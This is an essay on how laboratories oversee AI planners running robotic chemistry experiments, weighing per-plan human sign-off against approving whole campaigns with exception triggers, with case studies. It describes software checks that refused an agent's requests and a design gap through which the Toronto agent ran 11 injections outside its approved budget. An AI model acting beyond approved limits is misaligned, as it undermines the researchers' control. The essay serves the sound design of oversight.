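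*Agentic Laboratories of the Future* (2026), apparently the paper by Cong and colleagues that the article quotes, takes a narrower approach, requiring human approval for "ambiguous, surprising, or high-consequence steps". This rule would probably let the failed injection go ahead. The paper also acknowledges that an agent can't reliably refer a problem to a person if it doesn't recognise the problem. Cong's default is safer when the planner itself decides which steps need approval, because comparing an action with a written list is easier than judging how much the action matters.

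Either rule is weak if it exists only in a prompt, since a language model can misread or ignore it. In the Toronto experiment, the agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had enabled execution, and the software blocked it regardless of the agent's reasoning. A laboratory that adopts the default rule should also enforce it in software.

### What waiting costs

The following figures are illustrative, not measured. A sequential loop of 40-minute experiments can run 36 a day. If a person must spend 10 minutes signing off each plan and is available for eight hours, the laboratory runs about 10. The tenth starts 20 minutes before the reviewer goes home, and after it finishes the equipment is idle until morning.

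Most of the loss comes from the hours when no reviewer is present. With reviewers available around the clock, the laboratory could run about 29 experiments a day, so reading the plans reduces the daily total by about seven and the 16 hours without a reviewer remove another 19. Even a reviewer who approved every plan instantly would allow only about a dozen experiments in an eight-hour day. Adding a second shift would therefore help much more than shortening the form.

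| Arrangement | Experiments a day | Chances a day for results to change the plan | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 36 | 36 | Nothing |
| Sign-off on each plan, at any hour | About 29 | About 29 | Every plan, with all earlier results |
| Sign-off on each plan, eight hours a day | About 10 | About 10 | Every plan, with all earlier results |
| Daily approved batch | 36 | 1 | A list of 36 plans |
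| One approval for the campaign | 36 | 36 | The limits |

Approving a whole day's batch at once lets the lab run the full 36 experiments again, but early results can't change later experiments in the same batch. It saves the reviewer time only if they read each plan less carefully. At 10 minutes per plan, a batch of 36 takes six hours to review, and the reviewer would have to do this while the previous batch was still running, without all its results.

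How much redirection helps depends on the search. Liu and colleagues replayed their measurements to an agent that chose each injection after seeing the last result. The agent typically measured the best of the 28 wells at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. A chemist's fixed list would probably do better than a random one, so the disadvantage of a fixed batch should be smaller than this comparison suggests.

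Each added approval point gives human reviewers more work. The progressive automation model that R&D World describes calls for human validation at every transition in a four-stage cycle. At 36 cycles a day, that would mean 144 checks, which would take 24 hours at 10 minutes each.

Faster equipment also increases the number of experiments lost to each review. If experiments took four minutes instead of 40, requiring sign-off on every plan would cut the daily total from 360 to 34. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, while people still decide what to test next. People can keep pace only if each of their decisions covers many experiments.

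Waiting can also ruin a sample. Solvent may evaporate or absorb water between two steps, and Canty and colleagues' platform had no sensors to track this. Its scheduler therefore allowed no gap between steps that had a maximum waiting time. A laboratory with such steps should ask for human approval before the whole series begins.

In Liu and colleagues' timeline, a real case to compare with the illustration, the longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. The agent submitted 13 wells during that time, an average of one every 39 minutes. If each submission had required consent, the work would have stopped until the researcher returned. The timeline doesn't measure how long a careful review takes, but a laboratory could find out by recording when each request arrives, when the reviewer opens it and when they answer.

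### When a review pays for itself

A simple decision rule compares the expected loss that a review prevents with what the review costs. Review pays when

$$p\times d\times L>c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the plan is faulty, $d$ is the probability that the reviewer detects the fault, $L$ is the loss avoided by catching it, and $c$ is the cost of the review, including delay.

Suppose that 2% of plans are faulty, a reviewer catches half of the faults and each review costs $20. Review then catches a fault in 1% of plans, so it is worth doing only if a fault would cost more than $2,000. It is worthwhile if a fault would destroy a $50,000 instrument, because it saves an average of $500 per plan, but not if a fault would waste $500 of catalyst, because it then saves only $5.

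The $20 estimate for $c$ may be too low. In the delay illustration, the laboratory lost 26 experiments to ten daily sign-offs, or 2.6 per sign-off. If each lost experiment is worth $20 and the reviewer's 10 minutes cost $10, then $c$ is $62 and the break-even loss rises to $6,200. It would rise further if the reviewer rejected sound plans.

Under the rule, it is often better to review a campaign's limits than its individual experiments, because one mistake in the limits can affect every run. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the limits contain a mistake that would waste $500 in each of 40 experiments, or $20,000 in total. A single $20 review of the limits would save an average of $200. Reviewing 40 plans separately, each with its own 2% chance of a $500 mistake, would save the same average amount but cost $800. A review of the limits can only catch mistakes that are visible in them, such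 as a temperature range that exceeds the reactor's rating.

The detection rate is the easiest of the four quantities to overestimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests considering automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. But a reviewer who approves everything may be seeing only sound plans or missing the faulty ones. To tell which, a laboratory could slip a few deliberately faulty plans into the queue, with the hardware disconnected.

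### Injury and irreversible harm

King notes that a wrong instruction sent to laboratory machines can break equipment, use up materials that are hard to replace or put people in danger. Equipment and materials usually have a price, so the rule fits those losses fairly well. Injury has no price, and setting $L$ to a large number does not solve that problem.

The value of a review depends on how likely a plan is to be dangerous, which nobody knows. Suppose a laboratory values preventing a serious injury at $10 million and expects its reviewer to catch half of the plans that would cause one. Each review is then worth $5,000 if one plan in a thousand is that dangerous, but only $5 if one in a million is. Several hundred safe runs would be consistent with either rate.

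The rule also doesn't account for who bears the risk. The laboratory benefits from skipping the review, but a technician may suffer the burn and may never have agreed to that tradeoff. Expected values work best for losses that a laboratory can absorb and average over many experiments. Successful runs can't make up for a death, and a laboratory that has burned down can't run more experiments to recover the loss.

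The same problem arises when the planner weighs risk itself. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the choice of the next experiment as picking the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)]+\eta\,I(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Cost}(a)-\kappa\,\mathrm{Risk}(a)$$

Here $U$ is the usefulness of the outcome, $I$ is the information gained, and $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ set the weight of each term. With any finite weight on risk, a dangerous experiment can still score highest if it is expected to yield enough information. That trade-off may be reasonable when the risk is a wasted reagent, but not when it is an explosion.

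Human review is also not enough by itself, because reviewers can miss dangerous plans. For severe harms, a laboratory should first set limits that the planner cannot exceed, whatever the expected benefit, then use human review to look for dangers those limits don't cover. The law sometimes requires approval regardless of the result of the calculation.

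## Sign-off on each experimental plan: what reviewers catch and miss

The argument for making a chemist sign off every plan before a robot runs it has four premises:

1. Planners make errors that matter.
2. A qualified chemist would recognise those errors.
3. The chemist will look carefully every time.
4. The delay costs less than the errors would.

Each premise affects part of the decision rule $p\times d\times L>c$. Errors that matter make $p$ and $L$ large, and a short delay keeps $c$ small. The detection rate $d$ depends on both knowledge and attention. If a careless reading catches nothing, then

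$$d=k\times a$$

where $k$ is the chance that the chemist would recognise a fault when reading carefully and $a$ is the chance that they do read carefully. A chemist who would recognise 70% of faults and reads 70% of plans carefully catches 49% of them. Laboratories should estimate $k$ and $a$ separately because they need different remedies. Reading more slowly won't help a chemist who doesn't know that two reagents attack each other, and knowing more chemistry won't help one who has stopped reading.

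### Do planners make errors that matter?

AutoLabs, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory system, turns a chemist's request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that fills and processes racks of vials. A supervising agent assigns parts of the job to five other agents, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, add steps such as heating, and write the final list of instructions. Conventional code then converts the list into a file for the robot.

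Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLabs*, tested 20 configurations of the system on five experiments, running each configuration ten times. The easiest experiment was a set of eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol. The hardest was a timed study of four reactions, each stopped at six points between 15 and 150 minutes, using two plates of vials. The researchers wrote a correct procedure for each experiment by hand and compared the generated ones with it, using two main scores:

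$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad \mathrm{nRMSE}=\frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c,v}\left(x_{c,v}-x^{*}_{c,v}\right)^2}}{\max(x^{*})-\min(x^{*})}$$

The first score, $F_1$, measures whether the plan has the right steps. $P$ is the share of generated steps that appear in the correct procedure, and $R$ is the share of correct steps that appear in the generated plan. The second score, nRMSE, measures errors in the amounts. $x_{c,v}$ is the planned amount of chemical $c$ in vial $v$, $x^{*}_{c,v}$ is the correct amount, and $N$ is the number of chemical-and-vial pairs. A perfect plan has an $F_1$ of 1 and an nRMSE of 0.

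The best configuration for steps averaged an $F_1$ of about 0.87 over the five experiments, and the best for amounts averaged an nRMSE of about 0.03. If a generated plan and the correct one both had 20 steps, an $F_1$ of 0.87 would mean 17 or 18 steps matched.

Some mismatches are harmless. Many of the extra steps the most capable agents wrote only split one addition of water into several, which wastes robot time but produces the same mixture. Other errors would ruin the experiment. In a test with battery electrolytes, the request said that one ingredient would come as a 1% solution, but the weaker models treated it as pure. A 500-microlitre mixture that should contain 0.4% of the ingredient needs 200 microlitres of the solution. A plan with this mistake would add 2 microlitres, leaving the ingredient a hundred times too dilute.

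The agents used GPT-4o and o3-mini, OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer planners probably have lower error rates. Switching from GPT-4o to o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason through problems in steps, cut the error in amounts by 75% when one agent did all the work and by 83% when several shared it. The scores are also mostly for written plans. According to R&D World, the robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments.

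Better models still make errors that spoil whole batches. In October 2026, a system built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon planned 384 reactions, nearly all of which contained two ingredients that react badly with each other. The first premise therefore seems sound, although the errors in both projects were more likely to waste time and materials than to hurt people.

### Would a chemist recognise them?

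The 384 reactions were part of a project at Molecule.one, a company whose robotic laboratory runs experiments proposed by an AI system called Maria. Chemists there reviewed plans in two projects during 2026, correcting a likely fault in one and missing a serious fault in the other.

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes the earlier project, which connected GPT-5.4 to Maria. The project aimed to improve one of several important types of reaction. Its main result concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to join carbon to nitrogen. This reaction gives low yields with primary sulfonamides, a family of molecules related to many medicines.

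Scientists wrote the prompts, and GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists read only the small group at the top of the ranking and chose four to test. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of that group, so readers can't calculate how often the reviewers rejected a proposal. Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the ranking ran in three phases. After each phase, chemists read a short list and wrote new prompts to steer the model. After the first, for example, they told it to fix the range of starting materials.

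One of the four proposals was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO to the coupling. Maria turned this proposal into grids of experiments, and the chemists made small corrections. The largest was to avoid dimethyl sulfoxide as a solvent, because they were concerned it could react with the stronger oxidants included for comparison. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, told R&D World, "Humans gave the final go-ahead on experiments, making minor corrections to experimental procedures."

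Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. Under the optimised conditions, the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated the reactions for 14 pairs of starting materials by hand at a larger scale. The yield improved for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight.

Sign-off works well for problems like the solvent choice, because the solvent was in the written plan and the concern came from known chemistry. If dimethyl sulfoxide had used up the stronger oxidants, they would have looked worse than they are, and TEMPO would have looked better by comparison. The higher yields show that TEMPO works, but nobody ran the grid with dimethyl sulfoxide, so it is unknown whether the correction helped.

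Reviewers can also reject good plans. The chemists found the TEMPO proposal surprising, and Jastrzębski says that the system's own output described TEMPO as unlikely to help and proposed it as a way to study how the reaction works. A reviewer who turned down anything unfamiliar would have rejected the proposal that led to the project's main result. The chemists also could not approve a good idea if the model had ranked it too low for them to see. Experiments supported three of the four proposals they chose and disproved the other.

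Google and Molecule.one started a similar project on 2 October 2026, using Gemini 4 Argon with Maria. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes it, drawing on a TechCrunch report. The researchers gave the system light guidance, asking it to look for valuable new reagents that make new reactions possible and to do all the steps in one container. Within three days it had a detailed plan to join two common molecular building blocks through a carbon–carbon bond by removing a single nitrogen atom.

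On 12 October, Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes. Chemists changed the plan, the robots started two days later, and the analysis was ready six days after that. The reactions made some promising intermediates, but the nitrogen atom did not come off as intended. When chemists examined the products, they found that two ingredients used in almost all the experiments were incompatible, which neither the researchers nor the software had noticed beforehand.

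One of the 384 experiments did work, and it didn't use the conflicting pair. The chemists ran their own checks, then asked the system to replace the problem ingredient and adjust other conditions. The next automated round succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts. In a final round of seven complete one-container reactions, six gave the intended product. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the whole project took 31 days.

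The chemists read the plan, which included both ingredients, and were willing to change it, but they missed the fault. Apparently they didn't know about, or didn't think of, the reaction between the two. Signing off each of the 384 experiments separately would probably not have helped, because a reviewer who doesn't know that two ingredients react will approve the pair every time. Repeated review helps more when each plan gives the reviewer an independent chance of noticing the fault. If that chance were 10%, the reviewer would miss the fault in ten plans in a row only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), and would almost certainly notice it somewhere in 384.

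This single case can't establish how often chemists miss faults. It also doesn't show that their review was worthless, because some of their changes to the plan may have prevented other failures. Missed faults are easier to count than caught ones because they leave hundreds of failed reactions rather than an edit to the plan. A laboratory could measure the effect of its reviewers' edits by running a few small reactions from the uncorrected plan alongside the corrected ones, provided the suspected fault posed no danger. At microlitre scale, the extra reactions would cost little.

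AutoLabs provides a more direct comparison, because Panapitiya and colleagues tested three levels of human involvement on the same five experiments.

| Human involvement | Who took part | What they could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody. A script told the system to use its best judgement | Nothing | More accurate than the non-expert mode on simple and moderate experiments |
| Non-expert | Three data scientists and software engineers | Answer the system's questions, but not volunteer corrections | Less accurate than no involvement on simple and moderate experiments |
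| Expert | One systems engineer who knew the robot well | Answer questions and correct mistakes | Most accurate on most experiments |

The researchers plotted the scores for the three levels on a chart, so the table shows the direction of the differences, not exact error rates. Expertise helped. In one experiment, the system left density out of its calculations but flagged the omission in a table. The engineer saw the flag, had the amounts recalculated, and thought a non-expert might have overlooked it.

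The poor result for non-experts is limited evidence about human review, because their instructions did not let them correct mistakes and they therefore weren't acting as reviewers. They also gave unclear answers to some of the system's questions. The result still suggests that a laboratory gains little from involving people regardless of their expertise. With one expert and three non-experts, individual differences could explain part of the gap.

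In one experiment, even the expert engineer didn't notice that the plan left out the stirring commands, and in another the engineer missed stirring and capping settings assigned to the wrong plates. In the timed study, the engineer let through a stirring speed of zero and an unnecessary delay. Panapitiya and colleagues point out that such details are easy to miss while concentrating on which chemicals go where. The engineer knew that reactions need stirring, so these oversights look like inattention, whereas missing the incompatible ingredients looks more like a lack of knowledge.

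### Will the chemist look carefully every time?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering many similar requests in a row. In a laboratory the two can reinforce each other, because each sound plan gives the reviewer another reason to trust the next.

Most of what psychologists know about automation bias comes from outside chemistry, especially from aviation and medicine. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. People monitored automation worst when other tasks competed for their attention.

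Hospital software provides a well-known example of approval fatigue. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those decisions may have been correct, because such software often warns about things that don't matter for the particular patient. But a habit of dismissing useless warnings can carry over to the rare useful one.

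These findings apply only partly to chemists. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to do, whereas reading the plan is the task of a chemist who signs it off. A chemist may also see ten plans a day rather than hundreds of alerts, and can usually spend ten minutes on one without putting anyone at risk. But chemists often approve plans between their own experiments, which divides their attention in the way Parasuraman and Manzey describe. A language model's plan also comes with a fluent explanation of why it should work, which could make a reader more trusting.

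Reviewers find it hard to stay alert when faults are rare. At the 2% fault rate from the earlier illustration, someone who approved every plan unread would be right 98% of the time. A reviewer who handles ten plans a day, or 50 in a working week, would see no faulty plans in 36% of weeks ($0.98^{50}$).

The AutoLabs engineer missed errors in stirring and capping even without such monotony. There were only five experiments, the engineer knew the goal was to make them as accurate as possible, and several plans contained obvious mistakes that should have raised suspicion. A chemist reviewing the fortieth plan of a routine campaign would probably do no better.

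Reviewers at a large laboratory can't read every experiment carefully. Molecule.one (2025) reported running 12,000 reactions a week for a month. Spending ten minutes on each would take 2,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 50 people. Even ten seconds each would take more than 33 hours a week. In practice, a "plan" at this scale is a grid, and each round in the OpenAI project covered about 5,000 reactions.

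A person who signs off a grid can still do useful work by reviewing how the software built it. The ingredients, the solvent, the order of addition, the ranges and the settings that every vial shares might fit on one page. A mistake there affects every run, as it does with a campaign's limits. A reviewer who reads only that page could miss an odd value in a single vial, but missing one usually does very little harm.

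### Does the delay cost less than the errors?

Signing off a whole grid causes less delay than stopping a sequential loop before every experiment, which can lose most of a day's work. In Google and Molecule.one's project, two days passed between Maria's plan and the start of the experiments. The chemists' changes took some of that time, and preparing the laboratory presumably took some too. The faulty round took eight days in total, from the plan to the analysis.

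Those figures give a rough estimate of when such a review saves time. If review alone had taken the full two days, it would have had to prevent an eight-day failure in one grid out of four to break even. If it had taken half a day, one in sixteen would have been enough. If the chemists read the plan while someone else prepared the reagents, the review might not have delayed anything.

The estimate counts only time, and only failures that ruin a whole grid. Reactions at microlitre scale use little material, so a laboratory might reasonably let a planner waste a few of them. The same fault in a large reactor would be harder to accept because it would waste more material, even if reviewers were just as likely to catch it.

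The fourth premise thus tends to hold when one signature covers many experiments and to fail when a fast loop has to wait for a signature before each one. A rule requiring sign-off on "each plan" does not specify which case applies, because a plan can be one vial or 5,000 reactions. The rule should also limit how many experiments one plan may contain, or the planner could comply by submitting every experiment as a single plan.

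### Making sign-off catch more

Supporters of mandatory sign-off can accept much of this and still argue that the review needs better design. Smaller batches, checklists, a second reviewer and highlighted changes are worth considering.

Smaller batches limit the damage when a reviewer misses something. If the robots had run eight of the 384 experiments first, the chemists could have found the incompatible ingredients after eight failures. But a small batch is also more likely to miss a useful result. Only one of the 384 experiments worked, and a random selection of eight would have had about a 2% chance of including it. Jastrzębski thinks that with fewer experiments available, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and never found its effect.

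A laboratory can keep most of both benefits by running a small pilot, having a person review the results, and then running the full grid. The pilot should use experiments that differ as much as possible, since eight reactions containing the same two ingredients can all fail for the same reason. The pilot and review add a day or more to the schedule, so they are better suited to new chemistry than to repeat rounds of a familiar reaction.

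Checklists direct readers' attention to things they tend to skip. AutoLabs has a software version called guided self-checks, which go through the plan seven times, looking in turn at unnecessary steps, units, waiting times, plates, solvents, transfers and how the plan describes each addition. An alternative, the unguided self-check, gives a reasoning model the whole plan and conversation and asks it to find mistakes, up to five times.

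Guided checks did more to improve the steps, while unguided checks did more to correct the amounts, cutting the error by 37% in the weakest single-agent version and by more than half in the others. Some of that gain probably came from the reasoning model that did the checking. Still, the result suggests that a human reviewer should also use both methods, with a checklist for settings such as stirring, capping and cooling, and an open-ended reading for the chemistry.

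The list should include recalculating one vial by hand, starting from the bottles on the shelf. This would catch the mistake with the 1% solution, because the same misunderstanding affects every vial that uses it. It would also catch an AutoLabs error in which an agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" into its calculation tool and got the wrong concentration back. Amounts based on that concentration would be wrong even if the rest of the arithmetic were correct.

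Another item could ask whether anyone has mixed each pair of ingredients before. A recipe with $n$ ingredients has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten ingredients give 45. That is manageable for one recipe but not for hundreds. The reviewer doesn't need to know the answer. A "no" is a reason to look the pair up or, if it is safe, to mix a tiny amount and see what happens. This might have saved the first round of Google and Molecule.one's project, where the reviewers needed a prompt to test something they had no reason to suspect.

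A second reviewer helps most when the first one's mistakes come from inattention. Two people who each catch half of the faults would together catch 75% if their misses were independent, but they often won't be. Each may relax because the other is checking, and two chemists with similar training may have the same gaps. A synthetic chemist and an engineer who knows the robot would make a better pair, since the chemist might question a solvent and the engineer might notice that the plan caps the wrong plate. They should write down their objections before seeing each other's.

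Software can also act as a second reviewer, but it isn't necessarily independent. A model that checks its own plan may repeat the assumption that caused the mistake. Giving the checker more documents doesn't always solve this. When Panapitiya and colleagues supplied AutoLabs with procedures from similar past experiments, the results improved in one configuration and got worse in another, according to R&D World. They attribute the decline to irrelevant or conflicting material in the retrieved procedures.

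Highlighting what has changed since the last approved plan saves the most reading. In the second round of the OpenAI project, the system proposed a cheaper relative of TEMPO, and a reviewer could judge that substitution in a few minutes if everything else stayed the same. But the reviewer may stop checking the unchanged parts, which may still contain a fault from the first plan. If the first plan omitted stirring, for example, the omission won't be highlighted in any later version.

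The software should therefore compare each plan with the laboratory's standard procedure for that equipment as well as with the previous plan. A missing stirring command would then appear as a deletion, which is much easier to see than a blank. The AutoLabs engineer similarly suggested giving the system itself access to the instrument's standard operating procedures. For a type of reaction the laboratory has never run, there may be no suitable standard, and the reviewer then has to read the whole plan.

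## Approving a campaign and referring exceptions to a person

A chemist can approve a campaign's objective, method, materials, ranges and budget once, then let the planner choose experiments within those limits without signing off on each one. The chemist has to decide again only when an exception pauses the work.

For the palladium coupling, the limits might be the same four ranges as before, for temperature, time, catalyst and base, with dimethylformamide as the solvent and a budget of 40 experiments. The chemist has much less to read than with 40 plans, but is also approving every combination of values within those ranges, including 150 °C for 90 minutes with the most catalyst and the most base. Four ranges give 16 combinations of highest and lowest values, and the chemist should look for the worst one, because an optimiser often ends up at the edge of the permitted ranges. If a combination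 looks wrong, the limits can rule it out, for example by allowing no more than 30 minutes above 140 °C.

### The Toronto campaign

In the University of Toronto experiment, Liu and colleagues let a language-model agent use an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The reaction they studied joins two molecules of *p*-toluidine through their nitrogen atoms to make an azo compound, one of a family that includes many dyes. The reaction needs an oxidant, and the wrong one can use up the starting material while making little of the product. The agent therefore had to find the product in the data instead of ranking the conditions by how much starting material had disappeared.

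The agent proposed six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four control wells, and chemists reviewed the design. People then pipetted all 28 mixtures by hand and left them to react for 16 hours before the agent began choosing wells to measure. A bad choice of well could waste a little sample but couldn't start a reaction.

The researcher stated the requirements, the agent drafted the limits, and the researcher approved them once. A separate switch labelled "Agent execution" also had to be on. The researcher could turn it off at any time, and the change took effect before the agent's next action that would alter anything in the laboratory.

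Approving a campaign is worth separating from permitting it to run. A researcher can then approve one before the instrument is free and enable it later, or suspend it to examine an odd result without having to approve the same limits again.

### From a request to an injection

The agent had no direct connection to the instrument. Each request went through four stages:

1. Software in the agent's own program checked the emergency stop, the execution switch, the campaign limits and the measurement method.
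2. The database server checked that the researcher had access to the project and that the sample existed, then opened a record for the measurement.
3. A service on the instrument's computer checked that no other session was using the instrument, that the method was on an approved list and that the queue had room.
4. Immediately after submission, software read the instrument's status to catch a run that had failed to start.

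Two computers each check the measurement method, so a fault in the agent's program alone would not let an unapproved method through. The budget and the list of permitted wells are apparently checked only once, in the first stage. A laboratory copying this design should also repeat those checks on the instrument's computer.

When a measurement finished, a background program copied the data into the project, updated the record for that well and sent the agent a short message to continue. The agent reread the saved state each time, so the campaign could survive a restart. The log recorded every tool call in order, with its inputs and result, and the agent could not edit it. Under campaign approval, nobody signs off on individual experiments, so people depend on this log to see what the planner did.

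### Twelve refused requests

The campaign used 20 injections, one for each of the 16 unmeasured wells and four repeats. Two wells never gave usable data, and the agent flagged both as probable failed transfers. Potassium permanganate at the highest strength gave the most product, about 30% of the theoretical maximum. The best wells of the next three oxidant systems gave only 7–8% as much, and their results were too close to rank. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and a pure sample gave the same signals.

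The 12 requests that software refused or deferred were among 465 tool calls that the agent made in its main chat room.

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | An endless loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending the budget twice on one well |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
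| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for the instrument |
| The researcher had not enabled execution | 1 | An injection without permission |
| The queue was full | 1 | Overrunning the instrument's 20-run queue |

The software refused only 12 of the 465 calls, but most of those calls can't have been requests to use the instrument. Ten of the refusals concerned individual injections, and the agent successfully submitted 31 injections in all, including some before the campaign. By that count, the software refused roughly one injection attempt in four. Nearly all of the refusals were traffic problems, which the agent usually handled by waiting or resubmitting.

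All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. During the 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, the agent submitted wells and analysed 16 results. This is good evidence that it could keep working within its limits without instructions, but little evidence about whether the checks would have stopped a bad request in that period, because no request needed to be refused.

### Choosing wells on a budget

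The researcher had asked for every well, so the physical campaign couldn't show whether the agent makes good choices when it has to leave some out. Liu and colleagues tested this by replaying the archived data in 23 simulated campaigns with different budgets.

The agent never found the best condition with a budget of one or two injections. It succeeded in two of three campaigns with four injections, and in all 14 campaigns with eight or more. One of those 14 was almost certain to succeed because its 28 injections were enough for the whole plate.

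The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, but the average of 14.5 for a random order is easy to beat. The best well was one of the six that held an oxidant at its highest strength, so measuring those six first would have reached it by the sixth injection at the latest. That rule benefits from hindsight, but the agent's advantage over a sensible fixed list could still be small or even negative. Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with such a list or with Bayesian optimisation, and they used only one plate and one language model, Claude Opus 5.

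The injection budget also affected the agent's strategy. In a single run, which may not be typical, the agent was given 28 injections, worked through the plate in order, and didn't measure the best well until the 21st. Setting a generous budget to be safe could therefore slow the search. The approval card should state whether the aim is to find the best condition quickly or to map the whole plate.

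### Where the Toronto limits leaked

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's database record, outside the approval step. It did no harm, because the person with authority wanted the change and the campaign finished after 20 injections anyway. But the approval card no longer described the running campaign. An amendment should get its own card, showing the old and new values side by side.

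The design allowed a second way around the limits. With the execution switch on, the agent could submit single injections without an approved campaign, and it submitted 11 this way before the researcher approved the card. None counted towards the budget, so more than a third of the agent's 31 injections fell outside the limits meant to govern its work. This hardly matters when each injection uses 0.2 microlitres of a finished mixture. If each run made something new, the budget should count everything the planner does, including runs outside an approved campaign.

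During the campaign, Liu and colleagues used neither the emergency stop nor the separate button that cancels the agent's current turn. They also haven't tested a campaign in which a defined event pauses the work and a person decides whether to resume it. The Toronto study therefore provides good evidence about approving a campaign but almost none about handling exceptions. Someone can easily test a stop by pressing it while the instrument is running plain solvent, then checking that the queue freezes and that nothing restarts by itself.

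None of the checks assessed chemical hazard, so they would have passed a request involving a dangerous mixture as long as the well was on the list and the method was approved. Liu and colleagues suggest adding El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent, before a person approves the limits. A hazard check would matter much more in their planned extension, where the agent chooses which reaction to prepare next.

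### Which events should stop the work

*PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that has a more developed way of handling problems. An agent runs an instrument that wears away a surface with an ion beam and identifies the fragments by mass. Every measurement destroys the spot it examines, so a mistake uses up the sample.

A researcher reviews each study twice before it starts. One review asks whether the measurements would answer the scientific question. The other covers the executable version, starting with its safety limits. The researcher then launches the run by hand, and the agent chooses one of four responses at each checkpoint:

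- accept the result and continue
- correct a setting by a formula in the plan, then measure again at a spare spot
- repeat the measurement once with the same settings
- hold the run until a person answers

The plan also separates hard criteria, which invalidate a measurement automatically, from advisory ones, which the agent may weigh in context. In an 8.1-hour run of 35 measurements, the agent made three corrections and diagnosed a disturbance in the ion source that no rule covered. The study took less than two hours of a researcher's attention. The researcher could also change the plan during the run, using the kind of procedure that Toronto's budget change needed. Every change went through the same software as the agent's and had to stay within the safety limits.

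A laboratory that makes compounds needs triggers suited to its chemistry. The examples below are suggestions.

| Trigger | Example | What software can do first | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Reactor pressure climbs faster than in earlier runs | Put the reactor in its safe state | Whether to restart |
| Failed control sample | A well with a known result gives a different one | Repeat the control once and hold back recent results | Which results to discard |
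| Unexpected product | A large signal that matches no expected compound | Keep the result out of the optimiser | Whether to make more of it |
| Falling performance | A standard reaction gives less each time | Run the standard again | Whether to replace a reagent or repair the instrument |

A fixed threshold for a sensor can miss a problem that shows up in the pattern of readings. *HERA* (2026) describes an example from outside chemistry, in which an agent measures quantum devices. In one check, the current leaking through a device rose more than proportionally with the voltage, although the voltage was within its permitted range. The agent stopped and waited for the operator, who judged the leakage acceptable and let it continue. The stop proved unnecessary, but it only delayed the work, and continuing without a check might have ruined the device.

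Control samples can reveal faults that no machine reports. At Argonne National Laboratory, Robertson, Shkroba and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the path to autonomy*, followed the decay of coloured battery chemicals that react with air. Their control wells lost colour from the top down, which showed that air was getting through the plate's sealing film. Another time, a misaligned robot picked up the plate it was supposed to be filling and did not register the error. *AEGIS* (2026), also from Argonne, explains that such silent faults are especially harmful in a self-driving laboratory because the bad data goes into the model and affects the experiments it suggests next.

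A trigger for unexpected products works only if software can interpret the measurement. Robertson and colleagues tried nuclear magnetic resonance, which provides a lot of information about molecular structure, but interpreting the overlapping signals required too much human supervision. They switched to measuring how much light each well absorbed. This gives a single number, which makes it easy to set a threshold, but a by-product of a similar colour could be mistaken for the compound they were tracking.

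The Toronto data contains a result that might have been worth referring to a person. As the amount of permanganate doubled from one well to the next, the product signal went from 30% of the best well's value to 78%, down to 27%, then up to 100%. The instrument maker's software found the same dip. It could be real chemistry or a pipetting mistake, and with one well per condition nobody can tell which. The agent could inject the same well again, but if the mixture was wrong, a second injection would only repeat the misleading result. Finding out would take a fresh reaction, which only a person could prepare.

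Setting a trigger for falling performance means deciding how many bad results are too many. Óptima's rule on RoboChem-Flex was to halt after five zero-yield or no-peak results in a row. According to Möller and colleagues, the agent's campaign had two zero yields in 23 experiments, while the human-directed campaign had 27 in 50. If the zeros had fallen at random, a streak of five would have been extremely unlikely at any point in the first campaign but would have had about a 68% chance of occurring in the second. A rule that suits one search could therefore halt another unnecessarily. After two or three zeros, running a condition already known to work would be a better test. If it still gives product, the instrument is probably fine and the zeros are real.

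*AI for Science in Space* (2026) treats a valid experiment that makes none of the desired material as a negative result only if checks on the execution and measurement support that interpretation.

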